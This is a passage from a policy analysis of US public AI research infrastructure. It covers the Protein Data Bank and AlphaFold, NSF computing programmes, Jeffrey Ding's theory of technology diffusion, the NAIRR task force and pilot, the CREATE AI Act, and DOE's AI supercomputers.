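The strongest case for shared data comes from biology. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. In 1971 scientists set up the Protein Data Bank at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York to collect the results, starting with seven structures. Researchers submit the position of each atom in a standard format, specialists check the entry, and anyone can download it for free. Journals gradually made submission a condition of publication.

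By 2020 the Protein Data Bank held about 170,000 structures. A common estimate puts the experiments behind each one at roughly $100,000, so replacing them all would cost about $17 billion. Governments and charities paid for most of that work over five decades, for reasons unrelated to AI.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, used these structures and large public databases of protein sequences to train AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 easily won CASP, a blind test that academics have organised every two years since 1994. Entrants predict shapes that experimenters have found but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and scientists regard a score of about 90 as comparable with an experiment. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, a biochemist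 at the University of Washington.

Supporters of broad infrastructure can fairly say that AlphaFold would have been impossible without the Protein Data Bank. No company would have paid for 170,000 experiments and given away the results. CASP also mattered because it gave everyone the same target and made progress hard to exaggerate.

The other side can point out that academics had the same data for years and did not build AlphaFold. DeepMind had plenty of computing power and could put a large full-time team on one problem. Its 2021 paper had 34 authors, 19 of whom contributed equally. Few university groups can work that way, because their members need separate projects and papers for their careers.

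Yet the final training run was small. It took about 11 days on specialised Google chips that DeepMind compared to 100 to 200 GPUs. That is roughly 26,000 to 53,000 GPU-hours, which Summit, the DOE supercomputer, could provide in two hours. DeepMind must have used much more computing on earlier experiments and failed designs, but a lack of very large public machines does not explain why a company succeeded first. Universities lacked a team that could spend years on the problem with enough computing to test its ideas quickly.

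The academic response to AlphaFold 2 supports this. Baker's group built RoseTTAFold after seeing DeepMind present its results, and published it in July 2021, on the same day as DeepMind's full paper. RoseTTAFold was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2 and much better than earlier academic methods. The group wrote that limited hardware might explain part of the remaining gap. Its GPUs lacked the memory to train on large proteins whole, so it trained on pieces of them. Microsoft also donated computing time to the project.

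RoseTTAFold shows that a university team with good data and moderate computing can follow a breakthrough within months. It is not evidence that the team would have made the breakthrough itself, because DeepMind had already proved the problem was solvable and described the general approach. The work was still valuable because Baker's group later adapted RoseTTAFold to design new proteins, and other scientists could study and modify its code.

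The Protein Data Bank is also an unusually favourable example, because its entries describe physical objects in a standard form and experiments can show whether a prediction is right. Few of the datasets that Foster and colleagues wanted, such as models of the economy or the healthcare system, would have those advantages.

### Test systems for computing research

Computer scientists sometimes need equipment they are free to break, and Foster and colleagues doubted that commercial clouds could provide it. NSF has funded several systems for this purpose. In 2014 it gave $10 million each to Chameleon, led by the University of Chicago, and CloudLab, led by the University of Utah.

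On an ordinary cloud, a customer rents part of a server, and the provider's software keeps customers apart. On Chameleon or CloudLab, a researcher can take over the whole server and replace its operating system with an experimental one. A team can also build its own small cloud and test whether one simulated customer can steal data from another, which could harm real businesses if done on Amazon's machines. FABRIC, led by the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, lets researchers reprogram the equipment that forwards data between sites across the country, which no internet provider would let them do with live traffic.

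CloudLab's operators reported in 2019 that nearly 4,000 people had run more than 79,000 experiments on it in four years. One team repeatedly tested hundreds of CloudLab servers and found that supposedly identical machines could differ enough to distort research results. That study needed many ordinary servers and permission to examine them closely, so a supercomputer with a long queue would have suited it poorly.

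Some of this work no longer needs a public system because commercial clouds have become less restrictive. Amazon, for example, has rented out whole servers since 2018. But customers still cannot change the provider's network or the software that runs the cloud. It is also hard to trace how many experiments led to better commercial systems, and the total number of experiments does not measure this.

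### The supercomputer centres of the 1980s

The supercomputer centres that Foster and colleagues cited as a precedent date from 1985, when NSF chose sites at Cornell, Illinois, Princeton and San Diego. It added Pittsburgh the next year. According to Stewart and colleagues, NSF justified the centres by the science that only supercomputers could make possible, and people gave little thought to costs and benefits at the time.

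The centres' best-known products had little to do with simulation. NSF built the NSFNET network so that researchers could reach the machines from their own campuses. It became the main backbone of the American internet before commercial networks replaced it in 1995. At the Illinois centre, Marc Andreessen, a student, and Eric Bina, a staff programmer, wrote Mosaic. Mosaic, released in 1993, was the first web browser to become widely popular, partly because it was easy to install and displayed pictures alongside text. Andreessen later co-founded Netscape, and Microsoft based its first Internet Explorer on licensed Mosaic code.

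Programmers wrote Mosaic on desktop workstations and did not need a supercomputer, but they worked at a centre that existed because NSF had paid for one. Supporters of either kind of funding can therefore cite it. The lesson may be that skilled people with some freedom will produce useful things near a big machine, even if nobody asked for them. It is also hard to know what the centre added. Tim Berners-Lee had invented the web at CERN, the European physics laboratory, and other graphical browsers already existed, so the web would probably have spread without Mosaic, though perhaps more slowly.

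The Princeton centre failed. It had chosen a new supercomputer from ETA Systems, a company that its parent shut down in 1989. NSF withdrew its support, and the centre closed soon afterwards. The other centres used different machines and carried on, so spreading the money over several sites had limited the damage from one bad choice.

### Unused hours, small awards and abandoned data

A broad programme wastes money in less visible ways. Of the 13,226 XSEDE allocations that Simakov and colleagues studied, 4,688, or about a third, went completely unused. These were mostly small, so the unused hours came to only 11% of the total. Recipients used 97% of the hours in the largest 1% of allocations and 39% of the hours in the smallest quarter. The chips were not necessarily idle, because operators could run other people's jobs, but people had still spent time requesting and approving each unused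 allocation.

Awards can also be too small. The median XSEDE allocation was 50,000 core-hours, which a modern server with 128 processor cores provides in 16 days. If 10% more time really leads to 15% more papers, managers could get more papers from the same machine by giving fewer projects more time each. At that rate, doubling one project's hours would multiply its papers by about 2.8, while giving the extra hours to a second project would only double the total. Boudou and McKeon did not test changes that large, and the gain would probably be smaller. Still, their result is a reason not to divide computing time as widely as possible.

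Datasets have a different weakness. People prefer creating them to maintaining them. The biologist Timothy Vines and colleagues tried to obtain the data behind 516 published studies of plants and animals. The odds that a dataset still existed fell by 17% with each year since publication. Some authors had lost track of the files, and others had them on obsolete storage devices.

Even a well-used database can lose its funding. NSF supported the main database on *Arabidopsis*, a small plant that geneticists study as a model for others, but phased out the money by 2013. The managers kept the database running by charging for subscriptions. This made it less open, and openness had been one of the main reasons to fund it publicly. A discovery cloud with dozens of reference datasets would repeatedly face the same choice between charging for access and losing a dataset, and its managers would need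 money to maintain old collections as well as to create new ones.

None of this infrastructure was built to train a large AI model. In 2021 XSEDE's machines had a combined peak speed of 28.6 petaFLOPS (28.6 million billion calculations a second). About 430 H100s would match that at the high numerical precision simulations usually need. Those H100s would take about 14 months to train the larger Apertus model. The XSEDE machines would have been far slower at training it, because they were at different sites and most of their chips were general-purpose processors.

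### What a broad programme could buy

Much of this is cheap compared with an AI supercomputer. XSEDE and its main machines cost the federal government about $51 million a year, so the $430 million a year the task force wanted would have paid for eight such systems. It could also have paid for many more people like those who helped LIGO, and for long-term care of several large datasets.

Thousands more scientists could then run standard analyses through a website, and students could learn on real equipment. Small AI projects would benefit too. For example, NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes how Cornell researchers used a starter allocation to test how well AI systems untie virtual knots.

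Whether the programme could support another AlphaFold depends on the size of its machines. On a 64-GPU cluster like the hypothetical ones described earlier, AlphaFold's final training run would have taken two and a half to five weeks, assuming similar chips. That is practical for a university team if it can also use the cluster for the experiments that come first. A collection of eight-GPU servers would be much less useful, because the same run would take four to nine months on a single server.

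The larger Apertus model would have taken nearly eight years to train on the 64-GPU cluster. If the government spent everything on broad infrastructure, academics could adapt and test models of that size, but they would have to wait for somebody else to train them.

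## What national leadership in AI depends on

Stanford HAI and Foster's group both promised to protect American leadership in AI, but they had different things in mind. In its blueprint, Stanford HAI linked leadership to basic research that companies cannot do alone. Foster and colleagues linked it to how widely a society uses cloud platforms, large datasets and simulation. The ATOM Project wanted the country to have the best open models. The word has at least four meanings, and each favours different spending:

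| Meaning of leadership | Typical measure | Spending it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Having the most capable models | Scores on tests of ability | Very large machines for a few expert teams |
| Making the basic discoveries | New methods and influential papers | Researchers' time, and enough computing to test ideas |
| Using AI widely in the economy and the sciences | Share of people, firms and laboratories using it | Training, cloud services, datasets and support staff |
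| Having the people to do these things | Number of AI graduates and where they work | Scholarships, salaries and equipment to learn on |

A country can lead in developing AI and trail in using it. The Scaffold's *24th place* reports Microsoft data from January 2026 on the share of working-age people who use generative AI. The United States, which leads in frontier models, ranked 24th at 28.3%. The United Arab Emirates ranked first at 64% and Singapore second at 60.9%, though neither is known for frontier research.

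### Ding's argument for spreading technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that wide use matters most. His 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, is about general-purpose technologies such as electricity. These technologies keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more valuable.

The usual theory is that a country becomes dominant through what Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, called "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes that summary and contrasts it with Ding's view, which goes roughly like this:

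1. A general-purpose technology adds little to a country's output while only a few industries use it.
2. Other industries need engineers who understand the technology well enough to adapt it to their own work.
3. The country that trains the most engineers of this kind therefore spreads the technology furthest, even if it did not invent it.
4. Over several decades, that country's productivity grows faster than its rivals', and it becomes more powerful.

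Ding calls the schools and training programmes in the third step "skill infrastructure". He tested the argument on three industrial revolutions.

In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding attributed Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution to the gradual spread of iron machinery through its whole economy, rather than to cotton textiles, its most famous new industry. Iron machinery spread faster in Britain than in France or the Netherlands. Mechanics' institutes held evening lectures for working people, and trade associations put engineers in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs.

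In the late nineteenth century, Germany had outstanding chemists and a leading chemical industry, but it was the United States that overtook Britain. Ding argues that this happened because American manufacturers in many industries adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts.

Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s but did not become the leading economy, contrary to the usual theory. Computers spread further through the American economy, partly because universities had created computer science degrees, and American productivity surged in the 1990s. This case is the most useful of the three because the two theories predict different results. Ding also used data from a larger group of countries to test whether those with stronger software engineering skills use computers more widely.

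Ding applied the theory to AI and concluded that the United States was better placed than China. China's strengths were in research spending, publications and patents, while the United States had more software engineering skill and its businesses had adopted more information technology. He also concluded that American politicians worried too much about keeping inventions from China. In an interview reposted in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026), he compared the contest to a marathon in which countries build AI into their economies over decades.

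### Objections to Ding

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a roundtable in which five reviewers and Ding debate his book. Drezner thought the book's theory explained the past better than it guided policy, because nobody can be sure in advance which technology will turn out to be general-purpose. If green energy mattered more than AI, a country would probably need to train people differently. Ding replied that researchers can make a reasonable guess by counting how many fields of technology mention an invention in their patents.

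Drezner also pointed out that the benefits arrive decades later, when the politicians who funded them have left office. Ding cited the workforce programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act as the right kind of long-term investment, provided the government carries them out in full.

David Kang argued that Japan could never have overtaken the United States because its population was too small. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it needs only a quarter of American output per person to match the American economy. Ding answered that power depends on efficiency as well as size. In the early 1990s, Japan's output per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total output reached 71%. China's total output is now about 65% of America's, so in Ding's view China is still further from matching the United States than Japan was at its peak.

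The objection that matters most for a research cloud came from Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who pointed out that Ding does not specify what distinguishes good skill infrastructure from bad. Without that distinction, it is tempting to call a training system good simply because the technology spread. Ding accepted that he had not specified this. He suggested that decentralised systems might adapt faster to new demands but left the question to others. His theory therefore gives a government a reason to spend on skills, but NSF cannot use it to decide whether a new course, a shared cluster or a team of support staff would do more.

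### Which country uses AI more

Victor Seow, who also reviewed Ding's book, asked how a state would know that a technology had spread successfully. This is already a practical problem for AI. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compared surveys by SAS and Coleman Parkes, McKinsey and Microsoft, which disagree about who is ahead:

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
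| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

Even the Microsoft result depends on whether one compares percentages or numbers of users, since the percentages imply about 58 million users in the United States and 150 million in China. China also had five times as many factory robots as the United States in 2024, while three American companies had more than half of the world's cloud market.

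*The Economist* similarly argued in *China and America are racing to develop the best AI* (2025) that China had long been better at inventing technologies than at using them, but that the contest over use was closer than many Americans believed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Culbreth's *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (2026), said that China was "running a different kind of race" by concentrating on adoption while American companies pursued breakthroughs.

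A country can also spread AI without building the models itself. Airbnb's customer service relies on Qwen, a Chinese open model, and CSIS noted that part of America's success in adopting AI comes from such models.

### The advantage of having the best systems first

Others think national leadership depends entirely on having the most capable models. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the AI Race". QOSHE's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a column that rejects this view, summarises it as the belief that whichever country dominates AI will gain overwhelming economic, military and political advantages.

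Some of the most vocal supporters of this argument have money at stake. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told the new president in an advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Their financial interests are a reason to check the argument carefully, but do not make it wrong.

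The argument is easiest to accept where having a capability first matters more than spreading it widely. A government whose model finds serious flaws in common software could repair its own systems, or attack a rival's, before anyone else knew about the flaws, and it would not need millions of trained users to do so.

A small lead in AI can grow if better models make research faster, and this possibility has become harder to dismiss because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. Suppose two developers are six months apart and would normally progress at the same speed. The leader's model doubles its research speed, while the follower's weaker model raises its speed by half. In the next year, the leader makes 24 months' worth of progress at the old rate and the follower makes 18, so the gap grows from six months' worth to 12.

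The result changes if the follower can rent the leader's model. Both then make 24 months' worth of progress, and the gap stays at six months' worth, which the follower can cover in three months at its new speed. A growing lead therefore depends on three conditions:

- The leader keeps its best systems, or at least its best methods, to itself.
- Faster thinking leads to faster progress, even though researchers still need chips and time to run experiments.
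- Rivals cannot copy the results from published work, former employees or the finished models.

The first condition is partly met, because companies sell access to many of their strongest models but keep many of their methods secret. The other two are uncertain, and a shortage of chips could slow the leader as well as the follower.

This version also challenges Ding's theory. Wei and Solingen asked whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers quickly and can help spread itself. If an AI system can adapt itself to a hospital or a factory, the country needs fewer of the engineers in the second step of Ding's argument, and the country with the best model might also become the fastest adopter. Ding did not address this in his reply. AI may also spread faster than he expects, since Microsoft calls it the fastest-spreading general-purpose technology. But a better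 model does only some of the work of adopting AI in a hospital, which still has to connect the system to its records, check that it is safe and change how its staff work.

None of this is a strong argument for a public supercomputer. American companies already have most of the leading models, and the largest public machine has a tiny fraction of their computing power. Glenn Lockwood, the supercomputing specialist who criticised calls for public AI, thinks it makes no sense for the government to build its own capacity to train frontier models alongside theirs. Lockwood would have the government work with companies instead, and pointed out that DOE and NSF already rely on private suppliers for their successful machines. Someone who believes the first country to build the most capable systems will win should probably care more about how the government supervises, protects and uses the companies'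 models than about what academics can train.

### What academics add to models and discoveries

Companies produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The computing power behind such models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The most capable models are the least transparent, and developers increasingly withhold their training code and dataset sizes.

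These counts attribute each model to whoever trained it, even if others invented its methods. Nautilus' *The Public Cost of Private Science* points out that companies can use published academic research for free, while academics usually cannot use what companies discover. A method from a university might improve every leading model without adding to the academic total. Companies' growing secrecy makes it impossible to say how often this happens.

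Papers are a slightly better measure of discoveries. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an earlier analysis, which found that papers by company researchers had the most impact, but that papers by companies and universities together were more likely to contain new and important ideas. A university can therefore contribute to a discovery without owning the largest machine, though it may depend on a company that does.

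When companies lead AI research, the field may also become narrower. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites several studies that found that AI research was concentrating on fewer tasks and methods, especially where companies took part. If so, academics contribute most by working on what companies have ignored.

China accounted for 41 of the world's 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021, according to United Nations University. But Chinese developers can read an American paper as easily as American developers can, so making the most discoveries does not by itself give a country much advantage. Ding would say that the advantage goes to the country that uses the discoveries most widely.

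### Where the 82% figure comes from

Stanford HAI's blueprint cites an estimate that 82% of the algorithms used today came from "federally funded nonprofits and universities". If that were true of modern AI, it would be a strong argument for spending public money on academics.

*Building the algorithm commons* (Thompson, Ge and Sherry, 2021) reports that 82% of influential algorithms came from universities and other public or non-profit institutions. An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through several cities. According to *Study*, an announcement from the researchers' laboratory, MIT CSAIL, the team searched more than 1,000 papers and 50 textbooks for advances in 128 important families of algorithms over 70 years. They listed about 300 algorithms that were the first to solve a problem or improved on the best existing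 method, and could trace the authors and institutions behind 180 of them.

Stanford HAI's version differs from this in two ways. The team counted historical advances rather than algorithms in use, so a method from the 1960s could count even if a better one had replaced it long ago. They also classified institutions without finding out who had funded the work. In Stack Overflow's *Forget Moore's Law. Algorithms drive technology forward* (2021), Neil Thompson said he and his colleagues did not yet know, but he expected the money to have come from a mix of university budgets and agencies such as NSF.

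The US government cannot have funded the whole 82% unless it paid for a lot of research abroad. American institutions, including companies, produced 64% of the advances, so if both percentages refer to the same set, at least 18% came from public and non-profit institutions in other countries.

The method also favours universities, because it counts only algorithms that appeared in textbooks or papers and so leaves out any that companies never made public. That was a modest problem for the history of sorting, but it would be a serious one for AI today.

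The figure does not measure progress in AI. A companion study, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), excludes prediction from the algorithms it examines because prediction has neither an exactly defined problem nor a provably best answer. Training a language model is a prediction problem of that kind. Stanford HAI's own blueprint contained more relevant evidence about AI in its list of 15 well-known advances, 11 of which were made by companies.

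The study still supports public funding of universities, but it is an odd argument for a research cloud. Thompson said that mathematicians and computer science theorists developed many of these algorithms, and that university funding gave them the time to do it. They needed salaries and freedom more than GPUs. Thompson and colleagues also found that American leadership in algorithms had declined in recent decades, which suggests that past success is a poor guide to the present.

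### Where the people come from and go

In 2011, new AI PhDs were about as likely to join a company as a university. Ten years later, two-thirds went to companies and fewer than a quarter stayed in academia, according to Stanford HAI's blueprint. This loss of talent has been one of the main arguments made by supporters of large supercomputers.

The movement of AI researchers from universities to industry may have started to reverse. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that these graduates took jobs in academia instead of industry. Two years are too few to establish a trend. Companies may have hired fewer new graduates, and the researchers whom companies most want may still be leaving. If the change lasts, it will weaken the claim that academics leave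 because they lack large machines, but universities will need more equipment of every kind for the people who stay.

Immigration has mattered at least as much as equipment. Scientists originally from other countries made 40% of the algorithm advances at American institutions. Thompson concluded that American policy should make it easy for universities to recruit abroad. Ding, who wants engineers spread throughout the economy, called shutting out Chinese students self-destructive.

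Pay is another obstacle. Lockwood argued that the government will keep losing AI specialists until it offers competitive pay, a compelling mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. A public supercomputer might provide the mission, but its managers would still need money for competitive salaries.

### Do big computations by a few secure leadership?

Whether Foster and colleagues were right that leadership requires much more than this depends on what leadership means.

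If national leadership in AI means having the most capable models, critics of funding large supercomputers were wrong about computing in general, because the United States got its lead through big computations by a few American companies. They were right about public machines for academics, but neither those machines nor the datasets and courses the critics preferred could produce a leading model on any budget that Congress has considered.

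Researchers can make many basic discoveries on small machines, and the history of algorithms shows how much a country can gain by giving clever people time. But some methods show their value only in large runs, and academics cannot discover those without occasional access to a large machine. Stanford HAI cited economists who estimate that each dollar spent on innovation returns at least $4 to society, and perhaps $20. Those estimates are averages for all kinds of innovation, so they do not show whether the next dollar should go to GPUs or to salaries.

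Their claim is most convincing for wide use and for skills. At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour, $10 million would buy about 3.6 million GPU-hours. One team could use 2.5 million of them to train the 40-billion-parameter model in the earlier table and spend the rest on experiments. Alternatively, 73,000 students could each have 50 hours, enough to adapt and test small models in a course. If Ding is right about what makes countries powerful, teaching the students is probably the better investment, provided there are enough teachers.

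The exception is an open model. If a public team released one as useful as Qwen, the use of AI could spread far beyond the people who used the supercomputer. A model that nobody adopts would not have this effect, but the students would at least have learned something.

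## How the United States has divided the money since 2021

Since 2021 the United States has ended up with two systems. NSF coordinates computing, data and training for researchers across the country, mostly on machines that other programmes fund or companies lend. DOE is buying much larger AI supercomputers for its own scientific and security goals. The NAIRR Task Force had wanted a single national resource that did both jobs.

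### One plan for small and large users

The NAIRR Task Force finished its work in January 2023. Its report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), set four goals: more innovation, a more diverse group of researchers, more capacity for AI research, and trustworthy AI. It allowed universities, non-profit organisations, start-ups and other small businesses to use the resource. Stanford HAI had wanted to leave out start-ups and other small businesses at launch.

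The members put the cost at about $2.6 billion over six years:

| Use | Six-year cost |
|---|---|
| Computing, data, software and training from many providers | $2.25 billion |
| A central organisation to run the service | $370 million |
| Independent evaluation | $30 million |

The members worked largely from past spending. To satisfy its 19,000 users between 2016 and 2021, one agency would have had to spend just over $1 billion on advanced computing, or about $53 million per thousand users. The members assumed that a typical AI researcher would need about as much computing as those users, and allowed for growth. This method is reasonable for planning a service that gives most people a small amount of computing, but it is a poor guide to how much a team needs to train a large model.

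The task force's members also wanted at least one supercomputer that could train models with 1 trillion parameters. This goal does not necessarily require a very large machine, because the computation needed also depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token and how many tokens it trains on. By the usual formula, a model that uses all its trillion parameters for every token and trains on 20 tokens per parameter needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, or 83 million H100-hours. A trillion-parameter model that uses only 40 billion parameters for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens needs 2.5 million H100-hours. The task force mentioned two existing models of more than a trillion parameters, from Google and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and both used only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

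The spending rules would have kept the machine fairly small. No provider could receive more than $200 million, of which about $90 million would go to equipment. At the $40,000 per GPU worked out earlier, that would buy 2,250 H100s. They would need more than four years for the 83-million-hour run and about 46 days for the 2.5-million-hour one. The members allowed for using an existing supercomputer instead.

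Agencies would spread the rest of the money across many providers, spending $750 million on new ones every two years and making at least six awards each time. Each provider would operate for six years, so at least 18 would be running at once.

The capacity targets show how the members weighed small users against large ones. When the resource opened, it would offer 48 to 60 million hours on four-GPU servers. That would be enough to give 50,000 researchers 1,000 hours each, or to give 25,000 researchers the same amount and let 40 teams a year each train a model on the scale of GPT-3. Each of those teams would use as much computing as 625 of the researchers.

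The full target was about three times as large, but it assumed older chips. The task force's figures imply that training a model like GPT-3 takes 2.5 million GPU-hours. An H100 could do the same work in about 220,000 hours at the rate used throughout this report, so 5,600 to 7,200 H100s in constant use could meet the full national target. The ATOM Project later asked for 10,000 leading GPUs for a single laboratory.

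Most researchers would apply to the central organisation. It would answer requests for about $1,000 of computing within two weeks and send larger ones to quarterly review panels. Agencies could also attach computing credits to their own research grants. Unlike Stanford's blueprint, the plan would not guarantee anyone a basic amount of computing.

The plan covered data and teaching but gave them no fixed share of the $2.25 billion. The members proposed an open zone for ordinary research and a secure one for confidential records, with large datasets stored near the computers that would process them. They also wanted to test a "data commons", where researchers would improve one another's datasets and perhaps earn extra computing time. The central organisation would spend $5 million a year on data and $15 million on training and user support. It would teach people to use the resource but would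 not develop the general AI courses that Foster and colleagues had wanted.

### A pilot built on loans and gifts

Congress has not funded this plan as a whole. NSF instead took up the task force's suggestion of a quick pilot using existing computers, software and datasets. The pilot launched in January 2024 and was planned to last two years.

By September 2025, NSF had 14 other federal agencies and 28 private and non-profit partners in the pilot. Companies contributed computing, models and software rather than cash. Nvidia, for example, promised $30 million of cloud computing and software over two years, and Microsoft promised $20 million of cloud credits. Together, the two pledges equal less than 7% of the $750 million that the task force wanted agencies to spend on providers every two years.

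Donated computing still costs the government money. In December 2024, NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center a grant to set up and support research groups on Nvidia's donated cloud service (Bruch, 2024, *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research*). Without that help, some groups would probably have struggled to use the service at all.

In its first 18 months, the pilot served more than 400 research teams and educators in 48 states. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the total at about 900, in all 50 states, by September 2026. NSF also reported in a bulletin that it had chosen ten datasets to add. The pilot has grown on a small budget but is still far from the task force's opening target of 50,000 researchers. Even if each of the 900 teams and classes had ten members, the pilot would have reached 9,000 people in two and a half years.

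These counts also do not distinguish between a class exercise and a large research project. When NSF announced the next stage in September 2026, it wrote that the pilot had demonstrated demand for a national resource. But it did not say how many applicants it had turned away or how large the awards were, so the announcement is weak evidence of a shortage and does not show whether any team received enough computing to train a sizeable model.

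### The permanent operations centre

President Trump's July 2025 AI plan recommended a "lean and sustainable" organisation to run the resource. Two months later NSF invited proposals for one in its *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). On 1 September 2026 NSF announced the winner, the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) at the University of Texas at Austin.

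The two centres will build a single website for finding and requesting resources, connect the datasets and computers that others provide, train users, and gradually take over the pilot's work. Under the terms of the competition, they cannot spend the money on buying or running computers for researchers, and they do not choose which machines the government funds. NSF will review their performance after two years and may renew the award for another five.

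NSF offered up to $35 million in total for the operation centre, as FedScoop also reported, and the San Diego centre describes its award as $35 million over five years, an average of $7 million a year. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* mistakenly put the price at $35 million a year for up to five years, which would come to $175 million.

The task force wanted $60 million a year for the equivalent organisation, nearly nine times as much. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the task force's budget included $15 million a year for technical research and development, and because other teams still run parts of the pilot on separate grants. But the task force allotted $30 million a year to the website, training and data alone.

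NSF also pays for related work elsewhere. It plans to link the centre to regional computing hubs and to its data-infrastructure programme, for which it advertised awards of between $500,000 and $60 million. These programmes cover much of what Foster and colleagues proposed. The government has therefore spread the broad system over many small budgets, so its total cost is hard to determine and one part could easily be cut without anyone noticing.

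The stated goals have also changed, though the underlying services have changed much less. The task force wanted more diverse talent, whereas NSF now wants to expand the AI workforce and train the next generation of researchers and educators. The goal of "trustworthy AI" is now described as interpretability, security and trust.

### A bill without a law

The centre depends on NSF's ordinary budget because Congress has twice considered making the resource permanent but has not done so. The CREATE AI Act cleared committees in both chambers in 2024 (Axios, 2024) but did not become law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced it in March 2025.

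The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) would give NSF a year to establish the resource and require at least three full-time employees to oversee it. An outside organisation would run it, and a committee led by the White House science office would set its direction. Agencies on that committee could contribute money or computing time but would not have to.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 and added a requirement that the different resources work together. The committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists no later step. A Senate bill, S. 4441, would also place the resource within NSF, according to Congress Docket. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

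Unanimous support in committee has not been enough, partly because bills compete for time and can be combined with more contentious proposals. Roll Call (2026) reported that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were drafting a wider AI bill that would make the resource permanent and also override many state AI laws. A member who supports a permanent resource could easily vote against the package because it would override state laws.

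### DOE's machines and the Genesis Mission

The biggest purchases are going ahead without a new law. In October 2025 DOE and Nvidia announced two AI supercomputers for Argonne National Laboratory. Solstice would have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, and Equinox would have 10,000. DOE and the chipmaker AMD announced two more machines, Lux and Discovery, for Oak Ridge. Companies are paying part of the cost, and under the Oak Ridge agreement they will also share the computing power.

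Solstice would have as many GPUs as the public resource Anthropic considered ideal in 2021, and its GPUs would be much faster, but Anthropic had imagined academics using that resource.

In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. It puts the Department of Energy in charge of combining the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories into one platform for AI-driven research. The mission's priorities include nuclear energy, advanced manufacturing, critical materials, biotechnology, quantum technology and semiconductors.

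Control of this programme is concentrated, but its contents are broad. Its shared data and automated laboratories would fit Foster and colleagues' proposal. NSF also has a part, and said in its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) that it would pay for very large AI-ready datasets and systems that run experiments automatically.

DOE's laboratories and their partners are the natural users of the new machines. University scientists already compete for time on DOE's leading computers through INCITE, and DOE could use a similar process for Solstice. But a chemistry project to find a better battery material would fit the Genesis priorities much more easily than a computer science project to train a language model ten times on different data.

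### Horizon in Texas

NSF's own large machine is Horizon, the main system of the Leadership-Class Computing Facility that TACC is building in Texas. American researchers in any field of science or engineering can compete for time on it if their work would be impossible on a smaller system. TACC designed Horizon with about 4,000 Blackwell GPUs and many general-purpose processors for simulations.

That makes Horizon almost exactly the size of the 4,000-GPU machine imagined at the start, with faster chips. It could train the model with 40 billion active parameters in less than 26 days if nobody else used the GPUs. But the team training the model would have to share them with scientists who want to model earthquakes or the atmosphere, and reviewers would have to agree to give one AI model most of a month of computing time.

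Horizon also connects the two approaches better than anything else in the American system. Dan Stanzione, who runs TACC and sat on the task force, expects the Texas facility to provide the computing and data infrastructure that the national resource's users will need for large projects. TACC will therefore help small users navigate the resource and also manage one of the few machines that can support their work as it grows.

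### What the budgets favour

The annual sums are very different:

| Programme | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Task force's plan (not funded) | About $440 million a year | Computing, data, training and support |
| NAIRR operations centre | $7 million a year | Website, coordination, training and support |
| Texas facility, including Horizon | $81 million requested for 2027 | Construction of a large machine for all fields |
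| AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge | $1.2 billion requested for 2027 | Very large machines for DOE |

The $1.2 billion figure comes from R&D World. It is about 15 times the request for the Texas facility, nearly three times what the task force wanted each year for the entire national resource, and 171 times the annual cost of running the operations centre.

However, the table understates what the government spends on broad access, because the centre's $7 million buys no computers. ACCESS, the service that replaced XSEDE, still allocates time on many NSF machines, and the resource's users can get time on some of them too. The 2027 figures are also only requests, which Congress does not have to follow.

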